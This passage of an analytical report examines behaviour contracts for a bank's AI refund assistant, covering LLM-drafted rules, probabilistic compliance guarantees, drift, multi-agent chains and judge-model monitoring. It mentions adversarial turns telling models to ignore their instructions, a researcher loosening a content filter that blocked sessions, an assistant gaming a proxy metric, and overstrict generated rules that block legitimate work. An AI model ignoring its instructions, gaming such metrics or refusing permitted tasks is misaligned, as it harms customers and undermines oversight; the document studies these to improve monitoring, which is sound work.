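Tests can also differ from live traffic. Bank employees tend to write test messages in whole sentences with one request each, while customers may type fragments, change the subject or paste in a bank letter. Suppose the assistant handles 200,000 conversations a month, 5% are of a kind that the tests leave out, and it breaks a clause in 4% of those. That makes 400 violations a month, which more tests of the same kind would not reveal. Drawing tests at random from recent traces, with personal details removed, gives better evidence, but it still cannot cover customers who arrive after a new product or a price rise.

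The result also applies only to the system the bank tested, so it is out of date once the provider changes the model.

### Wording, conflicts and proxies

Vague terms are easy to overlook when everyone thinks they know the meaning. The bank's rule is to refund the first overdraft fee in any twelve months. Suppose a customer paid a fee in March without asking for it back, then paid another in May and asks for a refund of that one. She gets nothing if the rule covers only the first fee charged, but she gets the refund if the rule allows one refund every twelve months, since she has not used hers. Two programmers could each write a different reading into clause 3 and pass their own tests. The policy department has to choose between the readings, and the contract should include this case as an example.

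The opposite mistake is to follow the policy's wording too closely. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a document-review paper unrelated to the airline study of the same name, reports that first drafts of rules may overfit to the policy's examples and phrases. Its system therefore rewrites each rule to describe the effect the policy is meant to prevent. For example, a bank that bans the phrase "guaranteed approval" presumably also objects to "you can't be turned down".

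Other clauses are clear but cannot work together, or cannot work at all. Suppose clause 6 said that the assistant may not use any account data before the identity check. The check has to compare the customer's answers with account data, so no customer could pass. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found this fault in rules that a language model had extracted from τ²-bench's retail policy. The model turned an instruction to authenticate the customer at the start into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it.

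Yu and colleagues' software removes such faults one rule at a time, but two rules can each pass its check and still block one another. The broader clause 6 would block clause 7 if the complaints system accepted only cases with an account number. A customer complaining that the bank has locked her out could not pass the identity check, and so could not complain. Xiao and colleagues test a whole set of contracts by checking whether all the assumptions and guarantees can be true together. If they cannot, their software lists the smallest groups of contracts that clash.

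A set of clauses can be logically consistent, and so pass that test, but still leave the assistant with nothing useful to do. For example, an assistant that never calls a tool complies with every clause about refunds. The drafter should also list a few ordinary requests, such as the one from the customer with the $30 fee, and check that the assistant can fulfil them without breaking a clause. For conflicts that remain, the contract needs an order of precedence, with clauses on personal data presumably near the top.

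A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what the bank cares about, and the assistant can satisfy it without achieving what the bank wants. It could meet clause 7 by opening a complaint in all 200,000 conversations, but the complaints team would then have to find 4,000 real complaints among 196,000 others. The bank can add a limit on unnecessary referrals, say one in five, so that people notice if one figure improves while the other gets worse. Clause 10 has a similar weakness, because a transfer to a queue that nobody staffs at night still counts as a transfer.

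Xiao and colleagues' results show how much a compliance figure depends on which clauses are included. They replayed 4,464 recorded conversations from τ²-bench, which scores an agent by the final state of the database. Claude 3.7, an older model from Anthropic, reached the right final state on all four attempts in 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. There was no task in which it did this without breaking at least one procedural rule. However, in 97% to 99% of its successful conversations, it broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A bank might have a good reason for that rule or might have forgotten why it exists. If the purpose of each clause is written beside it, a reviewer can tell whether frequent violations matter.

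### Equal treatment

No single trace can show equal treatment, so the contract has to define a set of conversations to compare.

A bank can test for unequal treatment using pairs of conversations that differ only in the customer's name, dialect or language. This isolates the cause, but it covers only the differences the tester thought of. The bank can also compare groups in live traffic. If the assistant grants 90% of eligible requests in English and 88% in Spanish, the bank needs about 3,800 eligible requests in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. The groups may also differ in ways that justify different results, and the bank may not record characteristics such as ethnicity.

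Clause 3 reduces the risk of unequal treatment in refund decisions, because eligibility depends on the ledger. The risk is greater where the assistant has to interpret language. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 monthly complaints are in Spanish. If the assistant misses 4% of those and 0.1% of the rest, it misses about 20 in total, which is within the bank's limit, but it misses Spanish complaints 40 times as often as the others. The bank can prevent this by applying the limit to each language separately, which requires about 600 tests without a miss in each. A judge model that also reads Spanish poorly would hide the difference, so bilingual staff have to check a sample.

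### Drafting clauses with a language model

A large bank may have thousands of pages of policy, and the procedure above is slow, so researchers have had language models translate policy documents into formal rules that software can check. Some small trials went well. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model turned the airline policy into 16 rules in a single call, and the rules passed 32 of 33 human-written tests. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a model drafted a rule from one policy sentence in five separate runs. Three drafts passed all six hidden test cases on the first try, and the other two passed after the model fixed a syntax error.

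Larger trials turned up more faults. Yu and colleagues at the company Corners ran their extraction five times per policy and collected 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for retail. Structural defects affected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones. For example, some required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status. With a more powerful model, six of the 91 candidates still depended on information that the tool call did not contain, and one rule would have refused every call.

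A rule can also run without errors and still have the wrong meaning. One telecom policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. Yu and colleagues' system turned it into a rule against requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Structural checks could not detect the reversal, but the team found it by replaying recorded conversations with the rule applied. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in cases that the agent had completed successfully. A bank can run the same test with little effort if it has recorded conversations, which it won't have for a new assistant.

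Kang and colleagues looked for errors of meaning directly by comparing a checklist written by GPT 5.4 with the airline policy, line by line. Of the policy's 43 requirements, the checklist covered 34 exactly and 8 partially, and missed one. In the other direction, 5 of the checklist's 48 items were stricter than the policy, and 2 of those had no basis in it. The checklist also gave some passengers three free bags where the policy allows four. The same mistake in a bank's fee schedule would make clause 1 approve a wrong fee every time, so a rule should read amounts from the system of record and never contain copies of them.

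Overly strict checks can also prevent an agent from completing legitimate tasks. Kang and colleagues gave a judge model only the checklist and blocked the action if any item was unmet. The agent then completed 29% of the tasks that called for a legitimate change, compared with 44% when the judge also saw the original policy and could treat the checklist as advice. Because the judge's access to the policy and the checklist's authority changed together, their separate effects are unknown.

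Business documents also pose a problem of scale. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that extracted 3,896 rules from 115 enterprise documents. The rules covered 82.6% of the content, but 3.2% of them were hallucinated (unsupported by the documents) and 2.9% contradicted other rules. The system sent about 1,100 rules (28.6%) to people for review, mostly because they captured the main case but missed the exceptions, which are often what banks and customers dispute.

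The closest evidence for banking comes from *Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on turning Chinese financial regulations into programs. When given the raw text, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote correct code at the first attempt in about 53% of tasks. This rose to 61% when experts had first divided the text into subjects, conditions and constraints, and to 78% when the model also received explicit reasoning steps. Most of these tasks asked for only a line or two of missing code. On the 58 tasks that required a whole program, the model succeeded less than 1% of the time from raw text, about 35% with the experts' structure, and about 60% with the reasoning steps added. Newer and larger models would probably do much better, but careful preparation by people is still likely to help to some degree.

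Automatic checks can take over part of the review. *Hybrid AI Patterns* reports that simple programs found every structural fault that the researchers had planted in sets of rules, whatever their size. When language models reviewed code and prompts with 64 rules, they found an unreachable rule in only two or three cases out of ten. A common way to check meaning is back-translation, in which a model turns the formal rule into ordinary language for comparison with the policy. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that such a check found 26 of 31 errors, or 24 with a judge from a different model family. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett then formalise the back-translated text and use a logic program to test whether the two formal versions are equivalent.

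*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a commercial service from Amazon Web Services that translates a policy into logic and checks a chatbot's answers against it. Experts can read the rules in structured English, see warnings about contradictions, and run test questions, but this vetting is optional. In the strictest setting, the service had a "soundness" of 99.4% on a public set of questions, meaning that 0.6% of all its decisions, including rejections, were wrong approvals. Of the 179 answers it approved, 10 (5.6%) were wrong, and it approved only 169 of 1,131 valid answers. A bank that used this setting would have few wrong approvals but would need another way to handle most of its correct answers.

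Projects differ in how much work they leave to people. *interwhen* (2026) limits the human role to confirming that the formal rules match the policy and do not conflict. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a model drafted 45 rules for three customer-service policies, and people reviewed and corrected them. Two of the final rules were still stricter than the policies, and the set covered only requirements that software can enforce on tool calls.

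Back-translation can test only rules that exist, so it cannot reveal a requirement that the model overlooked. The airline checklist, for example, omitted a ban on changing the cabin class after the customer had flown part of the trip. Kang and colleagues found the omission by starting from the policy and looking for a checklist item to match each requirement. A reviewer at the bank should likewise start from the policy and check that each requirement has a matching generated rule.

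## Contracts that hold with a stated probability

Clause 9 of the refund assistant's contract forbids replies that blame, mock or pressure the customer. Suppose the clause said the assistant must never send such a reply, and the assistant sent one in every 10,000 replies. At one million replies a month, that makes 100 bad replies. The assistant would break the clause every month, but so would a version that sent 10,000 bad replies, so the bank could not use the clause to tell a good version from a poor one. A language model draws its words at random, and almost any reply has some probability. For conduct that consists only of the model's text, the bank therefore needs a clause that states how often the assistant may fail and how soon it must recover.

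A contract can still use "never" for actions that ordinary software can block, such as a refund above $50. Kaul and colleagues rely on that kind of enforcement and contrast it with the statistical guarantees of Agent Behavioral Contracts, a framework that Bhardwaj published in February 2026 in a single-author preprint with a notice of a pending patent. In August, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reported that the patent claim had been withdrawn, printed formulas that the first paper had withheld, and described the software as open source.

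### Hard and soft clauses in formal terms

Bhardwaj defines a contract as six parts:

C = (P, I_hard, I_soft, G_hard, G_soft, R)

| Part | What it covers | Example for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| P, preconditions | The state before the session starts | The latest fee schedule is in the document library |
| I_hard, hard invariants | Every state of the session | No reply contains another customer's data |
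| I_soft, soft invariants | Every state, with time to recover | No reply blames, mocks or pressures the customer |
| G_hard, hard limits on actions | Every action | Refunds total no more than $50 |
| G_soft, soft limits on actions | Every action, with time to recover | No more than five policy searches for one question |
| R, recovery | The response to a soft violation | The software asks the model for a new reply, or alerts staff if it has no remedy |

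Let C_hard(t) be the share of hard clauses that the system keeps at step t, and C_soft(t) the share of soft clauses. Provided the preconditions are true, a system (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract over a session of T steps if

P[C_hard(t) = 1 at every step t] ≥ p

P[whenever C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ at some step t′ from t to t + k] ≥ p

where t′ can't be later than the end of the session. In words, p is the minimum probability that a whole session goes well, δ is the share of soft clauses that the system may break without having to recover, and k is the number of steps it has for recovery.

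Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses, but at 200,000 conversations a month, a p of 0.99 allows 2,000 conversations with a hard violation. To limit that to 200, the bank needs a p of 0.999. In a ten-step conversation, the assistant then has to keep all the hard clauses at each step with a probability of about 0.9999.

The tolerance δ can also hide a persistent fault. The refund assistant has two soft clauses, so a δ of 0.5 would let it break one of them throughout every conversation. The formula also has only one k, but clause 9 allows one reply for recovery and clause 10 allows two. The bank can avoid both problems by applying the definition to each soft clause separately with δ set to 0.

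### What recovery changes

Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that has a 0.99 probability of complying at each of 100 steps. If the steps are independent, the probability that it complies at every step is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.366. If a recovery mechanism repairs 95% of violations in time, the probability of an unrepaired violation at any one step is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The probability of at least one unrepaired violation over 100 steps is then at most 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05, so the probability that every violation is repaired is at least 0.95.

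The probability of a session without any violation stays at 36.6% when the bank adds recovery. Bhardwaj describes recovery as transforming this probability into a 95% guarantee, but the 95% also includes sessions in which the agent broke a clause and then repaired the damage. On these assumptions, those make up about 58% of all sessions.

Whether a repaired violation is acceptable depends on what the customer has already seen. A customer who was sent a wrong fee has still received it even if the bank corrects it later, which is why clause 1 is hard. Recovery prevents this harm only if the software checks the draft and replaces it before sending. The formal definition accepts recovery before or after sending, so the bank has to state in the clause which one it means.

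Bhardwaj assumes independent steps for both figures, but only the first depends on that assumption. Suppose the agent fails at all 100 steps in one session out of 100 and complies at every step in the others. Its compliance per step is still 0.99, but 99% of its sessions have no violations. The second figure comes from adding probabilities, which is valid however the steps are related. The second figure also assumes that recovery works on 95% of the violations that occur, and a model that misreads a rule may misread the correction too. If recovery works half the time, the bound falls from 0.95 to 0.50.

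From the same calculation, Bhardwaj concludes that recovery turns an exponential decline in compliance into a linear one, but only the bound declines linearly. If steps are independent, the exact probability of repairing everything is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.951. This probability still declines exponentially as sessions get longer, though about twenty times more slowly than without recovery.

### Drift within a session

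An agent can also move away from its intended behaviour gradually over a long conversation. Bhardwaj measures this with a drift score:

D(t) = w_c × (1 − C(t)) + w_d × JSD(P_observed, P_reference)

The first term uses the weighted share of clauses that the agent is breaking. The second uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the agent's recent mix of actions with the mix in sessions known to be good. The JSD is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the two terms default weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

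Suppose half of the refund assistant's tool calls in good sessions are policy searches and half are refunds, but recently only a quarter have been searches. The divergence is about 0.05. If the assistant is also breaking one of its ten clauses, and all clauses count equally, the score is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Unless the bank gave the clauses different weights, leaking another customer's data would raise the score as much as a rude sentence would.

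Bhardwaj then models how the score changes over time:

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts without correction, γ is how strongly recovery pulls it back, and σ dW is random noise. Drift and recovery balance when D equals α/γ, so the score settles around that value. With an α of 0.02 per turn and a γ of 0.1, it settles around 0.2.

Part of the paper's central theorem is that expected drift stays below 1 if γ is larger than α. This adds almost nothing, because the drift score is defined so that it cannot exceed 1. An assistant that broke every clause and did nothing it had done in the good sessions would score exactly 1. Also, α/γ is an average, not an upper limit, and in the model the score is above it half the time.

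According to a more useful part of the theorem, the probability that drift exceeds α/γ by a margin η is at most exp(−γη²/σ²). In the example above, with σ = 0.05, the score would be above 0.4 at most 20% of the time. But the bank must estimate α, γ and σ from recorded sessions, so the bound is only as good as the model's fit to those sessions.

That fit is questionable. Bhardwaj ran 240 sessions of 12 turns with four models. With the contract in place, GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the twelfth. The other three models also drifted more in the second half. The equation predicts instead that a score starting below its long-run level will rise fastest at the start and then level off.

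The abstract reports long-run drift below 0.27, which is consistent with the highest observed score, 0.264. But the long-run levels Bhardwaj fitted to the data ranged from 0.26 to 0.50. Sessions without the contract had no drift score, so the test cannot show that the contract reduced drift.

The published averages also seem to omit the divergence term, which is meant to give early warning before a clause breaks. In the main test, each model's drift score equals, within rounding, the unweighted average of the share of hard clauses broken and the share of soft clauses broken.

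*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a more direct way to anticipate violations. Its software groups an agent's situations into a limited number of states and learns from recorded sessions how often one state leads to another. It can then estimate the chance that the current session will end in a violation, and intervene before it does. For example, recorded sessions might show that when a customer complains and then says goodbye, the session ends without a complaint case a third of the time. The software could then prompt the assistant to open a case when the customer says goodbye. The tests covered physical agents and self-driving vehicles, not banking. The approach also needs recorded sessions, whereas a bank can write a contract before it launches an assistant.

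### Chains of agents

A bank may divide a task among several agents. Bhardwaj's example is a loan process in which one agent collects the applicant's information, a second analyses the credit risk, and a third decides. For their contracts to combine, each agent's output must have the form that the next agent expects and satisfy that agent's preconditions. The first agent must not take actions that the second agent's contract forbids. If an agent repairs a violation, later agents must still be able to use the result. For example, if the second agent asks the applicant for new figures, the third must be able to read them.

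Even when these conditions are met, the guarantee weakens with each stage. If each of the three agents keeps its contract in 98% of applications and failures are independent, all three do so in 0.98³, or 94.1%, of them. If each of the two hand-overs also works 98% of the time, the figure falls to 90.4%.

The 94.1% depends little on whether the agents fail independently. If they always failed on the same applications, the chain would succeed in 98% of cases, and if they never failed on the same application, it would succeed in 94%. In the first paper, Bhardwaj warned that multiplying the probabilities is too optimistic when agents share a model. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that multiplying underestimates the success rate of a chain in which every stage must succeed, because shared failures spoil fewer applications.

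Shared failures are dangerous when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave 6,000 retail and financial tasks to two copies of a small Mistral model working in sequence, and scored the results with ordinary code. The first copy failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. This overlap was 79% when the second agent was a different company's model. Some of the overlap may come from the first agent passing bad work to the second, but copies that worked separately on the same task also tended to fail together.

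Suppose the refund assistant makes a particular mistake in 1% of conversations, and the bank adds a second copy of the model as a reviewer that also errs 1% of the time. If their errors were independent, 20 mistakes a month would get past both, compared with about 1,900 if their errors overlapped by 90%. The overlap may be different at such low error rates, but the bank should measure it before counting the reviewer as a safeguard.

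### Experiments with a financial adviser

Bhardwaj's main test used seven models from six companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played a financial adviser in ten tasks, such as retirement planning or debt consolidation. Each completed 30 six-turn sessions with the contract and 30 without, for a total of 420 sessions. With the contract, the prompt included the rules, and if the model broke a soft clause, the software prompted it once for a better reply. Without the contract, the prompt contained only a description of the task. GPT-4o-mini, itself one of the seven models, judged every reply against 12 clauses, so the results depend on how reliably it judges.

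Models kept an average of 97.3% of the hard clauses with the contract and 96.1% without it. The difference was statistically significant only for Mistral Large 3, which improved from 83.8% to 88.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which improved from 91.4% to 94.6%.

The probability that a session contains no hard violation is p, which these averages do not estimate. Mistral Large 3 still averaged 4.23 hard violations per session under the contract, so it probably breached the contract in most of its sessions. The software recorded hard violations but did not block them or ask for a correction, so the experiment provides no evidence for the third premise, that a bank can stop violations without relying on the model to comply.

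A separate test put four of the models under pressure in the third turn, when the user told the model to ignore its instructions, gave it contradictory policies, or pushed at the limits of what it was allowed to do. Hard compliance afterwards ranged from 91.1% to 100%. The largest fall was from 100% to 93.3%, for Llama 3.3 70B with contradictory policies. Contradictory policies are also the most likely of the three in a bank, where an old policy page can remain in the library beside a new one.

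The models ran on Microsoft's Azure platform, whose standard content filter blocked 40% to 60% of legitimate multi-turn sessions because the prompt contained contract language such as "prohibited" and "violated constraints". Bhardwaj switched to a less strict filter and softened the wording. A bank may not be free to loosen a filter, so it should test the full prompt on the platform it will use.

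### Revealed, caused or measured differently

In the main result, agents with the contract had 5.23 to 6.83 recorded soft violations per session and agents without it had 0.00 to 0.30, depending on the model. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect and compares it to a new test suite, which reveals bugs that were already in a program.

Bhardwaj replayed the sessions that ran without the contract through the same evaluator, with the same rules, and found almost no violations. If the violations had been there all along, the replay should have revealed them, so this explanation is implausible. That leaves two other explanations, which may both be partly true.

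The contract may have caused violations. Only the agents under contract had the rules in their prompts, and a model that reads a long list of rules may write stiffer replies or add so many warnings that it breaks a clause on tone or cost.

The measurement may also have changed. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 soft violations over six turns, with so little variation that nearly every session must have had about six. It kept 83.1% of its soft clauses, almost exactly five out of six. One clause that failed on every turn, whatever the task, would produce this pattern. A tone clause is unlikely to fail so regularly, but the contract's soft clauses on confidence scores and cost could, because the evaluator depends on other software to supply those values. If that software supplied an unsuitable value in live sessions and none in the replay, the results would differ for reasons unrelated to the replies. A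 second clause that began to fail on every turn, such as a cost limit that long sessions exceed, could also explain the late rise in GPT-5.2's drift.

The figures for the sessions without the contract are also inconsistent. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 98.7% of the soft clauses but had 0.00 soft violations. The two groups were probably counted differently.

A better test would give some agents the rules without the monitor and have people score all the replies without knowing which group they came from. Bhardwaj planned to have a human expert label 100 sessions as a check on the judge model, and promised the results in the paper's discussion section, but they do not appear there. A bank that compares two versions of its assistant can make the same mistake if it checks one live and the other from stored traces.

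### How much recovery achieved

In the 12-turn sessions, recovery succeeded 100% of the time for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% for Mistral Large 3. These rates are hard to interpret because of another experiment, in which Bhardwaj removed parts of the contract. Each of the four models averaged the same number of soft violations per session with recovery as without it (6.07 for GPT-5.2). Either the software counted violations before it corrected them, or the corrections made no difference to the replies.

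The paper describes each condition as an independent set of sessions, but results from separate random sessions would be unlikely to agree to two decimal places for all four models. The 600 sessions also used only about a fifth as many tokens each as sessions in the main test. Both facts are consistent with a single set of sessions scored under five conditions.

Removing recovery lowered the paper's reliability index, a weighted average of four measures, by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bhardwaj concludes that recovery contributes more than any other part of the contract. However, one of the four measures depends on recovery, and Bhardwaj and colleagues give its default weight as 0.20. Setting that measure to zero accounts for nearly all of the drop, even if the agents behave exactly as before.

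A bank that installs the software has to supply the recovery itself, because by default the program only sends a notification when the agent breaks a soft clause. Checking a reply takes less than 10 milliseconds, not counting the time a judge model needs to read it.

### Estimating the probability

To find p, a bank has to count the sessions in which the system kept the contract from start to finish. A sequential test updates the result after each session and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj calculates that such a test needs about 159 sessions on average to distinguish 95% reliability from 90%, and compares this with 18,445 sessions for a test of fixed size, but the larger number is for estimating reliability to within one percentage point, which is much harder. A closer comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues gives 58 sessions for the sequential test and 184 for the fixed-size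 test. The refund assistant needs 99.9% reliability, which takes thousands of sessions to support.

A test of fixed size also becomes unreliable if the team checks the results every day and stops when they look good. Bhardwaj and colleagues solve this with a running score that starts at 1. For example, to show that more than 80% of sessions keep the contract, the software can multiply the score by 1.125 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure. If each session's chance of success is at most 80%, whatever happened in earlier sessions, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the team checks. In simulations of 8,000 systems with a true success rate of exactly 80%, 4.7% reached a score of 20.

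Once the score reaches 20, the system keeps its certificate permanently. In one test, it remained certified through 340 failures in a row. The certificate is correct about the evidence up to the day of certification, but a bank needs a separate monitor to detect whether the assistant has become worse since then.

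## Detecting violations in tests and in live use

The second premise in the case for behaviour contracts is that a bank can detect violations with a tolerable error rate. The tolerable rate depends on what the bank does after an alarm. If the bank only wants to know whether its refund assistant is getting worse, it can use a fairly inaccurate detector, as long as the detector's error rates stay constant from month to month. False alarms waste staff time if staff read every alarm, and they affect customers if software stops the refund.

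### Four kinds of detector

Four kinds of detector check for violations of the ten clauses in the refund assistant's contract. They differ in what they can determine and how they fail.

| Detector | What it can decide | Typical errors | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic rule | Order of events, amounts, permissions, fixed patterns of text | Misses wording its author did not foresee; repeats a drafting mistake every time | Almost no cost; usually a fraction of a second |
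| System of record | Whether a refund or complaint case exists, and its details | Cannot show what the assistant told the customer or skipped | Little cost; seconds to a day |
| Judge model | What people meant, such as whether a customer was complaining | Misreadings, leniency, different verdicts on the same text | Cents per conversation; seconds to minutes |
| Human review | Anything in the trace, including faults that no clause names | Fatigue; disagreement between reviewers | Minutes of paid time per conversation; often days |

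Xiao and colleagues point out that a judge model's verdicts are harder to reproduce than a deterministic rule's. A bank can also test a rule like any other program. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) describes a simulated retail bank in which a program scored every session from the actions the agent executed and the messages it sent. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, checked that program with 22 tests. Rules are weaker at interpreting language. Huyut's program could recognise a disclosed balance in several number formats, but a rule of this kind would miss "a little under two thousand".

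A system of record settles questions of fact, such as whether a refund went through. Reading the conversation is a poor substitute. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports a test of AgentPex, software that uses judge models to check traces against the rules in an agent's prompt. One of AgentPex's main checks flagged only 48% of the simulated customer-service sessions that had failed.

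Judge models are cheap enough to check every conversation. AgentPex made about nine calls to GPT-5 mini per session, which took 139 seconds and cost roughly $0.019. At that price, the bank could check all 200,000 monthly conversations for about $3,800. A check this thorough has to run after the conversation because a customer will not wait 139 seconds for a reply. A judge that checks one draft reply against one clause can be much faster.

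If a person needs five minutes to read a conversation, reading all of them would take about 16,700 hours a month, or some 110 full-time reviewers, so people can only read samples. Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a GPT-4o judge and human annotators with an expert auditor on 522 customer-support cases. The judge agreed with the auditor more closely than the annotators did on almost every measure and worked about 15 times faster, even though the human labels were the majority of three passes. The questions were simple, such as whether a summary covered the customer's issue.

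### How well judge models agree with experts

Agreement figures can mislead when violations are rare. If the assistant breaks a clause in 0.5% of conversations, a judge model that never raises an alarm agrees with a perfect expert 99.5% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side answers yes. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the judge that never raises an alarm gets 0.

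*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence from a bank. It describes an assistant built at NatWest in the UK that questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments and sends them to the right team. The bank's specialists and a GPT-4.1 judge answered the same yes-or-no questions about the assistant's conversations. They agreed in 79% to 92% of cases on compliance, factual accuracy, relevance and the closing summary (the paper's conclusion gives 76% to 92%), but in only about 60% on empathy and customer frustration. These figures include agreement by chance. If both sides answered yes 80% of the time, chance would produce 68% agreement, and the 79% and 92% would correspond to chance-corrected scores (kappas) of about 0.34 and 0.75. Clause 9, which forbids blame, mockery and pressure, is closer to empathy than to factual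 accuracy, so the refund assistant's bank should expect its judge model to be least reliable on that clause.

The reliability of judge models depends heavily on how the question is worded. In Huyut's study, two judge models read the sessions and looked for replies that misdescribed what the agent had done. Huyut then coded 100 sessions without seeing the judges' labels. The judges' kappas with Huyut's codes were 0.81 and 0.92 on whether a reply denied an action that the agent had executed, but neither was above 0.09 on whether a reply gave an otherwise misleading account of the request's status. The judges could check a denial against a list of executed actions, but had no such list for checking whether a reply was otherwise misleading. The exact values are uncertain because one person did all the coding, but the contrast supports the wording of clause 5, which depends only on whether a reply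 states that the bank has paid or will pay a refund.

Experts also disagree with one another, which limits what a judge model can achieve. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts marking the same answers agreed with a kappa of 0.59, and the better judge models agreed with the experts at about 0.60. A bank should therefore first measure how well its own reviewers agree, but this does not show how well the judge performs. *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) cites kappas of 0.64 to 0.84 in support of its judge models for financial tasks, but those figures measure how far three finance professionals agreed with each other when they reviewed the judges' work. In a small pilot, *Fund2Persona* (2026), judges and people preferred the same one of two pieces of financial advice in 78.7% of cases, against 50% by chance. However, choosing the better answer is a different task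 from finding a violation.

The problem persists with a newer judge model. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade a student assistant that answers from policy documents, much as the refund assistant does. On a scale from 0 to 2, the judge's average score for correctness was 1.44, compared with 1.24 from people, and the kappa was only 0.14. The kappa was 0.40 for whether the answer was based on the retrieved text. For a bank, a judge that is too lenient is more dangerous than one that is too strict, because it misses violations.

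*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from a financial consultancy, lists other known faults of judge models. They can give higher marks to long or friendly answers and to answers from their own model family, and several judges can share a blind spot and agree on a wrong verdict. The first fault probably explains the missed complaint, since the assistant's reply to the annoyed customer was polite and fixed her latest fee. Huyut's results include an example of a shared blind spot. When a second copy of the agent's model reviewed its actions, the share of correctly handled loan-withdrawal cases stayed at 66.7%, probably because both copies miscounted the days. Payzun and colleagues recommend keeping the judge on a fixed version, checking it against expert labels and trying to mislead it. For dates and totals, the bank can use a rule instead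 of a judge.

### What rare violations do to an alarm

Suppose the assistant breaks one clause in 0.5% of its 200,000 monthly conversations. A detector catches 95% of these violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other conversations.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| No violation | 3,980 | 195,020 | 199,000 |
| Total | 4,930 | 195,070 | 200,000 |

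Only 950 of the 4,930 alarms (19%) are real, because conversations without a violation are 199 times as common as those with one. The detector classifies 98% of all conversations correctly, but its kappa is just 0.31.

The detector still saves reviewers a lot of work. At five minutes each, the alarms take about 410 hours a month to review, which requires nearly three full-time reviewers instead of 110, and the bank finds 95% of the violations. But four out of five alarms are false, and people who dismiss alarms all day may begin to dismiss real ones. Sharma and colleagues warn of this fatigue if minor style lapses appear beside serious breaches. The refund contract also has five clauses that depend on judge models. If each judge has the same false-alarm rate, together they would produce almost 20,000 false alarms a month, enough to occupy about eleven reviewers.

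Automatic blocking is harder to justify. Software that acted on every alarm would wrongly interrupt 3,980 conversations to stop 950 violations, or about 4.2 wrong interruptions for each right one. Blocking is worthwhile only if a violation does more than 4.2 times as much harm as a wrong interruption. That is probably true of revealing another customer's data but not of an impatient sentence.

Reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real far more than catching the last few violations does. If the detector caught every violation, 20% of its alarms would be real. If it still missed 5% of violations but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other conversations, 83% would be. Checking the flagged conversations a second time can have a similar effect. If the second check had the same error rates as the original detector and its errors were independent, about 980 alarms would remain,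 92% of them real, but missed violations would rise from 50 to about 98. Two judge models are unlikely to make independent errors, so the bank should use a different kind of detector for the second check where it can, as clause 5 does with the payment record.

The number of alarms is also a poor measure of the assistant's conduct. If the bank improved the assistant so that violations fell by 90%, to 100 a month, alarms would fall by only 17%, to 4,093, and about 2% of them would be real. A correction is possible if the bank knows the share of violations the detector catches, c, and the share of other conversations it wrongly flags, f:

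violation rate = (alarm rate − f) / (c − f)

In the example, this gives (2.465% − 2%) / (95% − 2%) = 0.5%. But the result is very sensitive to f. If the true value of f were 1.8%, the same alarms would mean about 1,430 violations instead of 1,000. To estimate f to within 0.2 percentage points, experts would have to label about 19,000 conversations without violations. Counting the alarms that reviewers confirm is simpler and removes f from the calculation.

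The bank still has to estimate how many violations the detector misses. Only 50 of the 195,070 conversations without an alarm contain a violation, so a random sample of 2,000 would more likely than not include none. The bank can instead add a few hundred known violations to the stream and count how many the detector catches. Invented violations may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the detector could miss a larger share of the real ones than this test suggests.

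The second premise is therefore strongest for clauses 2 and 4, where a correctly written rule applied to the trace makes almost no errors. For complaints and product advice, a judge model can help reviewers find the right conversations, but its alarms are too unreliable to act on without checking, and the bank's monthly figures for these clauses are estimates.

### When a correct outcome hides a broken procedure

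When a customer qualifies for a refund, the ledger entry is the same whether or not the assistant searched the policy first, so a test that checks only the final balance would miss a skipped search. Several 2026 studies measured how often agents reach the right result in the wrong way.

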